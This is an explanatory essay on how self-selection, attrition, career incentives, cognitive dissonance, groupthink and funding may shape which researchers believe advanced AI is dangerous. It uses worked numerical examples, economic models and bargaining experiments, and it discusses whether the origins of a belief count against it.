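# How self-selection and career incentives shape who believes advanced AI is dangerous

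## How a job can be tied to a belief about AI risk

People who know a lot about artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, and their opinions tend to follow their jobs. Safety researchers, whose main work is to study or reduce the dangers of advanced AI, mostly think those dangers are very large, while people in other AI jobs worry less on average. A person's risk belief is how likely they think a catastrophe from advanced AI is, and how bad they think it would be. Many people state theirs as a probability, nicknamed p(doom). They usually mean the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, thinks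 it is effectively zero.

Each side of the debate over AI risk has an unflattering explanation for the other's beliefs. Critics of safety researchers say they need the danger to be real because their field wouldn't exist without it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this charge in June 2023, in a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words for his firm, a16z (Guzman 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*). He borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition between the Baptists, who sincerely wanted alcohol banned, and the bootleggers, who made money from the ban. He argued that people who are "paid to be doomers", through a salary or a grant for raising alarm about AI, are probably bootleggers.

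The opposite charge is made against the staff of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The charge is that they need the danger to be small, or at least manageable, because their pay and shares depend on the company carrying on. Some of them take this charge seriously. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025), who was leaving a large funder of AI safety work, granted that a lab job can limit what a safety-minded person says in public, that the company may be an echo chamber, and that money may distort judgement directly.

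Academic AI researchers and forecasters are useful comparison groups because their jobs are less obviously tied to a view on AI risk. Academics' careers depend on peer review and grants. Forecasters estimate the probability of future events across many subjects, and the best, called superforecasters, were unusually accurate in past contests. But forecasters who came to think AI was very dangerous may well have left general forecasting for safety work, which would leave the less worried ones behind.

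Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Critics can charge that his salary depends on the danger being real, but also that it depends on the danger being small enough for Anthropic to keep building AI.

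### Five routes to the same pattern

A correlation between job and belief can arise in at least five ways: people enter a job because of their beliefs, leave it because of them, change their minds while in it, report their beliefs inaccurately, or have unequal chances of being heard. Several of these can operate at once, and formal models exist for some of them.

People self-select when they enter a field because of what they already believe. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes a related case, beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to specialise in trying to build it, a field known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). In one collection of predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than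 the median AI researcher outside that specialism. Stigma may also affect who enters. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews lab researchers off the record, told Qureshi (2026), in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label and puts impressionable young people off safety careers. If Sun is right, those who choose these careers anyway should have stronger convictions, though Sun thinks technical safety work is better shielded from the stigma than policy or journalism.

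Attrition also affects how worried lab staff are on average. When a very worried researcher leaves, the average falls a little, even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind. Jacob Coxon, for example, spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry altogether.

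People can also drop out of an argument well before any job is at stake. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) recirculates a post in which the economist Philip Trammell describes how this happens. People hear a first round of arguments for a surprising claim, and those who are unimpressed walk away. Those who stay raise objections, hear a second round, and so on. Suppose 1,000 people start, there are four rounds, and each round persuades 70 percent of those who hear it. Then 343 people reach the last round and 240 of them come out convinced, so the believers will correctly notice that 70 percent of the people who heard the whole case agree with it. But if all 1,000 had heard every round, and their reactions to each round were independent, only 24 percent would have accepted every step.

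Trammell's filter has a second effect that is harder to correct for. Sceptics leave at different steps for different reasons, and each reason will seem weak to most people who know the reply to it. One commenter on Noosphere89's post recalled becoming more worried about AI over four years, partly because the critics seemed not to address the main points. This could happen because the critics were wrong, or because the filter had led potentially better critics to do something else. The filter does not inherently favour alarm, since a community that specialised in arguments for AI's harmlessness would collect believers in the same way.

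Beliefs may also change after someone takes the job. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, that he had watched people begin with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist. He wrote that they then felt bound to stay consistent with their public position. Ng gave no names or numbers, so this is only an observation about acquaintances. He describes something close to motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one would like to be true.

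But people also learn things at work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, including a former lab scientist who attributed the insiders' outlook to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". Beliefs also sometimes move against the apparent incentive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began with the aim of reaching AGI as quickly as possible, but its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided within a few years that this was dangerous. MIRI is now among the most pessimistic organisations in the field.

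What people say publicly about AI risk can differ from what they believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sober phrasing for the press while, as Axios quoted him, "I hear the same people express fear privately." Self-censorship may be just as common at universities. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone there who raises the idea of runaway AI self-improvement risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The more sceptical interviewees suspected the labs of exaggerating, since companies that answer to investors have reason to overstate what their systems will do.

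The public may get a lopsided sample of beliefs even when everyone is candid. Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's resignation post within two days. A colleague who had weighed the same evidence and felt fine about it would have had no resignation to announce. Researchers' samples can be lopsided too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of people in the field, acknowledged that it had approached only people who already took existential risk somewhat seriously, and that nobody from MIRI was available. It therefore missed outright sceptics and some of the strongest pessimists. AI Impacts notes that people sorting into groups by belief biases the overall picture of expert opinion only when some groups supply more of the answers than others. This happens in practice, as 80 percent of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

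### The innocent explanation

People's jobs would correlate with their beliefs about AI risk even if everyone judged the evidence before them perfectly, as long as they had seen different evidence or started from different assumptions. Someone who studies the danger and finds it real has a good reason to take a safety job. An engineer who looks into the danger, finds it remote, and goes to build models may have reasoned just as well, although the two can't both be right about AI.

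A difference in average belief between two occupations proves very little by itself. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could explain some or all of the two-decade gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of their colleagues, so it treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias rather than a measurement of it.

Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, went public the same night as Coxon. Axios quoted him as saying that more senior employees there are generally more concerned. This may be because senior employees know more, including what they have seen of unreleased models. It could also be because worried people founded the company, hired other worried people, and promoted those who shared their outlook. Marks's remark is one manager's impression and is consistent with either explanation.

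### Turning the charges round

Arguments from motive are weak here because it is easy to find a motive for whatever lab staff say about risk. Calm staff can be accused of protecting the product, and frightened staff of advertising it. By late 2026 the second accusation had become more common. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. Other critics argued that the warnings were meant to bring about rules strict enough to keep competitors out. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that even if the risks are real and the warnings sincere, the warnings help sell the technology, since a machine able to end civilisation could presumably handle ordinary office work. Serazio may well be right about how the warnings help the company, but that leaves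 open whether the people giving them are biased.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that experts outside the big companies, and people who have quit them, are just as worried as those inside. He cited a large survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, and the views of well-known individuals. He counts Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, as unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The argument still seriously weakens the idea that alarm is simply a corporate product, but it does less to weaken the idea that alarmed people cluster together, both inside and outside companies.

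Many safety researchers have skills that other AI employers want, so one who stopped believing in the danger would lose a vocation and perhaps a circle of friends, but probably not a livelihood. Their critics can be accused of self-interest just as easily. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and academic scepticism could reflect either the independence of having no shares to protect or a fear of looking foolish.

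Both Andreessen and Ng partly concede the limits of arguing from motive. After calling his opponents bootleggers, Andreessen acknowledged that identifying them and questioning their motives is not enough, and that their arguments need to be answered on the merits. Ng wrote that he usually sticks to the issues because a particular person's motives are hard to guess. Incentives can be used to explain alarm or calm equally well, depending on who is being accused, so either explanation needs outside evidence.

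### Evidence that would tell them apart

The five processes do make different predictions, provided somebody collects the right data.

| Process | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Entry by belief | Recruits differ from their peers before they start, and change little afterwards |
| Attrition | Recruits hold mixed views, and those who later leave already differed from those who stay |
| Change on the job | Recruits start out like their peers and drift; people given a role at random drift too |
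| Self-censorship or exaggeration | Private or anonymous answers differ from public ones |
| Who gets surveyed or quoted | The gap shrinks when researchers sample each group at random and nearly everyone replies |

Records of what someone believed before taking a job are valuable and scarce. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in tech at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The record is good evidence that running a lab did not cause his worry, and it makes him a clear example of entry by belief, in which people choose a job because of what they already believe. But the example was picked in hindsight, since nobody looks for the 2013 conversations of people who worried then and later stopped. A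 proper study would question a whole cohort before they chose their careers and again years later.

Random assignment deals with the sorting problem because people given a role at random have not selected themselves into it. Trammell's thought experiment, in which randomly chosen people are made to hear every argument, is one version. Researchers can't assign careers at random, but they can assign small stakes or a side to defend and test whether people's judgements shift to match.

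One practical approach is to compare scientists who left frontier AI labs with those who stayed. Field and colleagues included seven current and four former frontier lab scientists. The current staff mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while the former staff were divided. This difference is suggestive, but it rests on only four former staff, in a study that 25 of 182 invited researchers joined, and it concerns the pace of progress more than the danger. Even with more data, the difference would be hard to interpret, because leavers may have thought differently all along, changed their minds after leaving, or only become free to say what their former colleagues also think.

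Unlike most claims about motives, Coxon's claim about executives can be checked by asking the same people the same question on and off the record. Axios' reporters wrote that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly worried over months of conversations. This fits Coxon's account, although people who talk to reporters are another selected group.

People may have excellent reasons for entering a field because of their beliefs about AI risk, or for changing their minds once they work in it, so a link between job and belief is not enough to show bias. To separate knowledge from bias, researchers have to give people the same information and vary only what they stand to gain, or wait and see whose predictions come true.

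## Theories of how jobs and beliefs become matched

Sorting alone can make two occupations disagree sharply about AI risk, even if nobody lies or changes their mind. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers have each settled on a probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and each then decides whether to go into safety work. The more worried they are, the more likely they are to choose it.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who enter safety work | Entrants |
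|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1% | 25 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 50% | 500 | 20% | 100 |

Before anyone chooses a career, the average estimate is 6.35 percent and the median is 1 percent. Afterwards, the 181 people in safety work average about 34 percent, with a median of 50 percent. The 9,819 who went elsewhere average 5.8 percent, only slightly below the initial average. In a survey, safety researchers' average estimate would be nearly six times as high as everyone else's, even though everyone answered honestly.

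The example leaves open who is right. If the true risk is 1 percent, nearly all the safety researchers overestimate it, and if it is 50 percent, most of the other researchers badly underestimate it. AI Impacts offers as a benchmark what randomly chosen people would think if they became well informed. Experts' views depend partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as general optimism. The 500 most worried researchers might be worried because they have read more than their colleagues, in which case safety work would have drawn the best-informed people, or because they are gloomier by temperament.

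Even with sorting this strong, 400 of the 500 most worried researchers work on something else, so other employers could have more very worried people between them than the whole safety field does. The size of the field also carries information that its average opinion hides. Suppose new evidence moves 500 researchers from 1 percent to 50 percent before they choose. The number of entrants rises from 181 to about 280, but their average estimate only goes from 34 to 40 percent. Someone who followed only what safety researchers believe would miss most of the change. (In reality the field also grows when funders offer more jobs, so its size is hardly a clean measure either.)

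Sorting can just as easily produce a staff that sees little danger. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay, describes a company whose project has a 10 percent chance of destroying the world. People's estimates of that chance vary at random, and the company hires those who think the risk is low enough to accept. All of its employees then sincerely underestimate the danger. If such a company hired only from the 1 percent and 5 percent groups in the table, its staff's average estimate would be about 2 percent. Nobody has to plan this, since a vague preference for candidates who fit the culture could be enough.

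### Joining, hiring and leaving

Real organisations keep sorting people after they join. The standard account is the attraction-selection-attrition model, which the psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out in 1987. In this model, an organisation attracts people who resemble its members, selects similar people from the applicants, and loses those who turn out not to fit (summarised in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). Over years, this makes the members more and more alike. Schneider concluded that people's attributes fundamentally determine how an organisation behaves.

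Suppose the founders of a lab think AI is dangerous but worth building carefully. People who think it should never be built don't apply, and neither do many who think the worry is silly. Interviewers favour candidates whose outlook is familiar. Hires who find the lab reckless or sanctimonious eventually leave. Opinion in the lab narrows around the founders' view, even though no one has changed their mind.

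Unlike theories in which the job changes the person, Schneider's model predicts that each employee's belief about AI risk will stay roughly constant while the spread of beliefs in the organisation shrinks.

Evidence for the attraction step is mixed. In *Do People Make the Place?*, subjects received job offers from two organisations and accepted the one they found more attractive. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which is only weak support. But people can satisfy a need for achievement in almost any job, while someone who thinks AI risk is imaginary has much less reason to spend a career on it. Attraction may well be stronger in safety work, then, than in an ordinary choice between employers.

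A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies*, writing as an OpenAI employee, described two of Schneider's three steps at the company. Many people worried about existential risk refuse to join, and those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. The commenter knew of only one person who had even arguably been fired for acting on such worries, and called the circumstances complicated. The commenter also guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't regard existential risk from AGI as a serious matter. This is one person's impression, and part of it counts against Schneider's theory. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year the commenter had been there, and newcomers from Google and Amazon had brought those companies' cultures with them. An organisation that grows this fast may take in new outlooks faster than it can filter them.

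### Coming to believe that a dangerous job is safe

In Schneider's model, people keep their beliefs and change their jobs. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens considered the reverse in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when a belief clashes with another belief or with their conduct, such as when they think of themselves as sensible but work somewhere they know is deadly.

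Their argument starts with a worker who has taken a hazardous job. Being afraid every day is unpleasant, and the worker has some control over what to believe, for example by choosing which information to pay attention to. Deciding that the job is safe gets rid of the fear, but a worker who feels safe takes fewer precautions and is more likely to get hurt. The worker adopts the comforting belief if the relief outweighs the added risk of an accident.

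Beliefs adopted this way tend to last. If good safety equipment comes on the market a few years later, workers who have persuaded themselves that there is no danger won't buy it, even when it is well worth the price. Akerlof and Dickens used this to argue that governments may have reason to require safety equipment that workers wouldn't choose.

The theory predicts that a person's estimate of the danger will fall after they take the job, and that employees who have accepted the danger will show little interest in new protections, even cheap ones.

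Studies of ordinary workplaces give the theory only limited support. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor 1984) reports earlier findings that workers in riskier industries saw more risk in their jobs, and that those who saw risk received higher pay for it. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes the same pattern in a survey of 496 workers. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, 24 percent called their jobs dangerous, and the proportion was higher where injuries were more common. So workers clearly recognize some dangers, but they could still underestimate all of them, since people who think every risk is half its actual size will rank the risks correctly.

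People who work in AI can hold comforting beliefs about its dangers more easily than loggers can about theirs. Loggers see their colleagues get injured, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on the scale that safety researchers fear. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, the prospect of an accident also restrains self-deception, because a worker who is wrong may get hurt. That restraint is weak for an engineer at an AI company, whose belief about a global catastrophe barely changes their own chance of dying in one.

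Lab employees can also ease the discomfort by accepting that the danger is large and concluding that their presence reduces it. Another commenter on *Irresponsible Companies* thought this was at least as central as the mechanisms in the essay. Employees think their company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. The commenter wasn't sure they were wrong, but found it worrying that staff at so many different companies thought so. If this is the usual response, employees' risk beliefs needn't fall after they join, and a survey measuring only how large they think the risk is would show no change.

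The same psychology could push a safety researcher towards alarm. Someone who gave up a better-paid career to prevent a catastrophe would find it painful to conclude that no catastrophe was coming. By Akerlof and Dickens's reasoning, safety researchers should become more convinced of the risk after they enter the field, with the largest increase among those who gave up the most.

### Shared denial

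Akerlof and Dickens's worker deceives himself independently of his colleagues. In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) asked when this kind of wishful thinking spreads between colleagues. In his model, each member of a group decides whether to put effort into a joint project, and their reward depends partly on their own decision and partly on everyone else's. They all see the same public news about whether the project is worth doing. While they wait for the result, they enjoy looking forward to success and suffer from expecting failure. When the news is bad, each can accept it and stop, or explain it away, feel better and carry on.

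Whether denial spreads through a workplace depends on whether employees who ignore bad news help or harm their colleagues. If a bank makes ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, the loans earn less but still earn something, so employees who ignore the bad news and keep lending help their colleagues. This makes the truth easier for the colleagues to face, which limits denial. But if the bank has bet everything on a failing scheme, every employee who carries on deepens the losses. Facing the truth then means accepting both that the scheme is failing and that everyone else is making the losses worse. The more colleagues are in denial, the more painful realism becomes and the more tempting it is to join them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It differs from ordinary herd behaviour because nobody has private information for others to copy.

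He derives an exact condition for when a group can go either way:

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

Here q is the probability of good news, θ_H is the project's value after good news, θ_L is its (negative) value after bad news, and 1 − α is the share of each member's reward that depends on what colleagues do. Suppose good news has a probability of 80 percent and the project is worth +1 after good news and −1 after bad. The left side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the condition holds if colleagues' choices account for more than 40 percent of each person's reward. Two identical groups that receive the same bad news can then settle into opposite beliefs, one realistic and one in denial, if their members care moderately about feeling hopeful. If they care very little, they all accept the bad news, and if they care a great deal, they all deny it.

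This theory makes two predictions that the others don't. Denial should be greater where people's fates are more closely tied and it is harder for them to leave, for instance because their savings or reputations depend on the organisation. In a hierarchy, realism or denial should spread from managers to subordinates, because managers' decisions affect subordinates more than the reverse.

Bénabou's cases fit the first prediction. Enron's employees held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved out, though they could have at almost any point. He also cites a study of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for investors. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. The managers were risking their own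 money, so they probably believed what they were telling clients. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in the mortgage business, in which case sorting would explain the result as well as denial does.

Frontier labs look much like the enterprises Bénabou considers most vulnerable, those that combine a new and complex technology with a likely large profit and a small chance of disaster. He also includes problems too large for one person to affect, such as global warming. An AI researcher can leave a lab fairly easily but would still live in a world where other people go on building AI.

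Bénabou's prediction about leaders is harder to reconcile with the OpenAI commenter's account. The heads of several labs have warned publicly about extinction, yet the commenter said most of OpenAI's staff don't take the idea seriously. In Bénabou's model, though, leaders influence subordinates through their actions, so a chief executive who warns of catastrophe while building AI faster would still make the truth harder for employees to face. The commenter gave a more mundane explanation, that most people see their work as just a job and have no strong views about where the technology is going.

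The model also applies to safety organisations, although less neatly. For them, the unwelcome news would be that the danger is small. Denial would spread among the staff only if carrying on as before made each of them worse off, perhaps by ruining their shared reputation. Bénabou mentions a variant in which people dislike disappointment more than they enjoy hope, which produces collective "defensive pessimism", but he thinks it describes fewer real cases.

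### Funding people who already agree

A field can become biased without anyone in it changing their mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, by the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017), begins with a medical disaster. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, and in the late 1970s cardiologists hoped to prevent them with drugs that steadied the heartbeat. Bernard Lown at Harvard had proposed the idea but was cautious about it, and his group judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

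Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. They cancelled Winkle's contracts after he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies. Morganroth didn't change his views and kept his funding. He published a great deal and chaired the manufacturers' conference on how regulators should evaluate such drugs. Even researchers without industry money came to use his measure by default. In 1989 a large randomised trial, led partly by industry-funded scientists, found that the drugs increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands or more.

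Holman and Bruner don't think the companies needed to corrupt anyone. To show how companies could do without corruption, they simulated a community of 20 scientists choosing between two treatments with true success rates of 50 and 45 percent. The scientists use whichever treatment they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, and some make the worse treatment look better. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and the newcomer adopts the method of someone already there, most often someone productive. A company then pays for extra trials by scientists whose methods make its product look better.

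The more the company spent, the less likely the community was to settle on the better treatment, even though funding did not directly affect anyone's judgement. The effect disappeared if all the scientists used the same method, because the company then had nobody to favour. Adding a public funder that rewarded the most productive scientists made the community even less likely to settle on the better treatment, since company money was part of the reason those scientists were productive. The community did considerably better when the public funder ignored company-paid trials in judging applicants.

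Comparing scientists' views before any of them are funded can distinguish this theory from the others. It predicts that those who later receive funding already differ from those who don't, and that their views stay the same afterwards. Under this theory, funding changes who publishes most and trains the next generation. Asking recipients whether the money influenced them doesn't test the theory, because they can truthfully say that it didn't.

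The mechanism requires researchers to use different methods, and those who study AI risk do. Some reason from general arguments about goal-seeking systems, while others test current models or look to the history of earlier technologies, and these approaches can lead to very different levels of concern. A philanthropist worried about extinction could support the people who rely on general arguments, and a lab could support the kind of test that its models pass. Either could change what newcomers to the field learn without influencing any individual researcher.

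### Distance from the technology

Confidence may also depend on how closely people work with a technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied how engineers established the accuracy of nuclear missiles, proposed that uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge about a technology, because they remember the awkward test results and the judgement calls. It is lowest one step away, among people who use or manage the technology and are committed to it, but see only the finished figures. It is higher again among outsiders and supporters of rival technologies. MacKenzie was rejecting the common assumption that the people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know little about it fear it.

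If this holds for AI, the people in a company who test and train models should be less confident in them than the people who build products on them or sell them. Someone who moves from testing to sales should become more confident without learning anything new about the models. Only this theory predicts that people at a middle distance from the models have the fewest doubts.

Myanna Lahsen found a more complicated picture when she observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. Many people in several places had a hand in the models, so she often couldn't separate those who produced the knowledge from those who used it. The modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' flaws. Being close to a technology can make people attached to it as well as aware of its faults. Producers and users of knowledge are also hard to separate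 in AI, where the engineers who train a model, the staff who test it and outside researchers all produce knowledge about it. An outsider may well find a failure that the builders missed.

The curve also describes certainty, which is different from worry. A researcher who can't decide whether the risk is 1 percent or 30 percent is less certain than a colleague who is sure it is 20 percent, but isn't obviously more afraid. Evidence that insiders are uneasy about how little they understand their models would support MacKenzie without showing that they expect a catastrophe.

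### Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Any of these theories could tempt a listener to dismiss what a safety researcher or a lab employee says about risk. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. Some factor, such as an employer or a circle of friends, influenced what a person believes about AI risk.
2. That factor has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.
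3. Anyone who learns that such a factor influenced their belief should become less confident in it.
4. So this person should become less confident about AI risk.

A well-known example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he probably held his view because of where he had studied.

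People can challenge the argument by denying that the factor is irrelevant. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that a causal explanation of a belief may give the person's reasons for it. He believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and also justifies it. "You only think that because you spent three years testing these models" may also give a reason for the belief, since testing models is a good way to learn about them.

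If any irrelevant influence on a belief should reduce confidence in it, people would have to doubt almost everything they believe, because upbringing and accident have affected nearly all of it. At the other extreme, Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good evidence can treat a helpful upbringing as luck and keep believing. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, for example, should doubt it.

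Vavova's own proposal, which lies between the two, is that people should lose confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Suppose you read some data about pet therapy in an experiment and find it convincing. The experimenters then tell you that they subliminally primed half the participants to misread the data, but won't say which half. There is about a 50 percent chance that you were primed. You can't rule this out by rereading the data and finding it convincing again, because your reading of the data is what is in doubt.

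Some philosophers think that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. AI risk seems a likely example, given how much depends on starting assumptions. Vavova accepts that reasonable people may differ in this way but doesn't think this removes the problem of irrelevant influences on belief. People can still break their own standards through bias or wishful thinking, and learning about such an influence may give them reason to suspect that they have.

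White argued that any force in worries about what influenced our beliefs comes from discovering that equally able people disagree with us. Vavova rejects this. If a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would be left to disagree, but people who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. This matters for any close-knit group, whether at a lab or in the safety community, because agreement among colleagues is no reassurance if the same influence reached all of them.

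In the invented example at the start of this section, the 100 entrants who put the risk at 50 percent did so before they had safety jobs. The usual accusation, that people hold such beliefs because of their jobs, would be false of them, since they took the jobs because of what they already believed. A critic would have to ask what first worried them, which might have been a friend, a temperament or a good argument. The accusation is much stronger if people change their minds after joining, as in Akerlof and Dickens's theory.

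Vavova's test also needs an independent way to compare one group's circumstances with another's. Cohen thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to study philosophy, so the difference between their graduates suggested that something other than evidence was at work. Safety researchers and product engineers don't see each other's workplaces as equally good places to learn about AI risk. Safety researchers point out that they study it full time, and engineers that they know how the systems actually behave. A neutral listener would want some other test, such as how each group's earlier predictions turned out. (Philosophers have had a similar argument over why philosophers of religion are so often religious.)

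Even a successful debunking argument wouldn't be evidence that a belief is false. If someone proved that every safety researcher's estimate came from a gloomy temperament, listeners should ignore those estimates and rely on the other evidence, which might still point to a serious danger. The same applies to reassurance from a lab employee who owns a lot of the lab's stock.

People who attribute others' views to self-selection or career incentives also have to consider whether the same explanation applies to their own. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can justify keeping their view in a disagreement by attributing bias to their opponents. This justification works only if they have some reason to think they are less biased than their opponents.

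### How much to discount a warning

How much weight a warning deserves depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't.

Suppose a listener initially puts the chance that the danger is real at 10 percent, then hears a warning from an advocate whose job rewards alarm. The advocate would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it weren't. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, and the advocate warns in 90 of those and in 540 of the other 900. The danger is therefore real in 90 of the 630 situations with a warning, so the listener should raise the estimate to about 14 percent.

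Suppose instead that the warning comes from an employee who would lose a lot by giving it. This employee would warn with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it weren't. In 100 cases where the danger is real and 900 where it isn't, that makes 30 warnings and 45 warnings, so a listener who hears one should put the probability of danger at 30 out of 75, or 40 percent. The employee usually stays quiet even when the danger is real, but their warning is much stronger evidence than the advocate's, because it is six times as likely if the danger is real, while the advocate's is only 1.5 times as likely.

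A statement against interest, a claim that would hurt the speaker's interests if people believed it, therefore carries extra weight. Some resignations from labs are obvious candidates. The same calculation applies to reassurance. If the advocate decides not to warn, the listener's estimate should fall from 10 percent to under 3 percent, while the employee's silence should lower it only to about 7.6 percent. A safety researcher who says a danger has turned out to be small deserves particular attention, as does a lab executive who says one has turned out to be large.

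But the executive's statement only counts as a statement against interest if the executive stands to lose something by making it. Critics who see lab warnings as advertising are in effect disputing the 0.05 probability that lab staff would warn about a harmless technology. If staff would warn with probability 0.3 whether or not the danger were real, their warnings would carry no information and the listener should stay at 10 percent. The dispute over whether lab employees' fears are a sales pitch is therefore partly about the probability of warnings about a harmless technology, which nobody has measured.

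Listeners can also mistakenly count the same evidence several times. If ten advocates like the one above reached their views independently, their warnings would raise the listener's estimate from 10 percent to over 86 percent. If all ten got their view from the same few people, and would always have warned or kept quiet together, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. Most real groups fall between these cases, and the theories of sorting and shared denial give reasons to place a close-knit community, whether alarmed or calm, closer to the second.

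## Experiments on whether a stake or a role changes belief

People may come to believe what suits their job, as Akerlof and Dickens suggest, and they may also choose jobs that suit what they already believe, as Schneider suggests. Experimenters can test for the first effect by assigning sides or payments at random, so that any difference in belief that develops between the groups must come from the role or the money.

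### Taking a side in a lawsuit

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with colleagues, ran some of the best-known experiments of this kind. Pairs of participants read 27 pages about a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a road accident. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each knew that the other had the same pages. Both guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had half an hour to settle out of court while their legal fees mounted.

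*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) collects the results of the early versions of this experiment. In a 1993 version with 160 participants, plaintiffs on average put a fair settlement $17,710 higher than defendants did, and their guess at the judge's award was $14,527 higher.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues varied when their 94 participants learned which side of a dispute they were on. Pairs disagreed about a fair settlement by about $26,000 more when both members knew their side before reading the file than when they found out afterwards. The timing shouldn't have mattered if people simply wanted to win. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If the same is true of AI risk, it matters whether someone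 first studied the arguments before or after taking a job that favoured one answer.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and found smaller effects in the same direction. Knowing one's side first widened the fairness gap by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary), compared with 1.09 in the original. Pairs who knew their sides first also settled less often, but this effect was so much smaller than before that a Bayesian analysis mostly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful. The evidence that a role distorts judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that this distortion stops people reaching agreement.

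Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested whether listing the weaknesses in one's own case narrows the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions. The participants were 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their course grade. In pairs that did not list weaknesses, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, a gap about 70 percent as large as the actual award of $30,560. In pairs that had to list them first, the gap was only $4,676, and 96 percent settled, compared with 65 percent of the other pairs. The experiment had only 49 pairs, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

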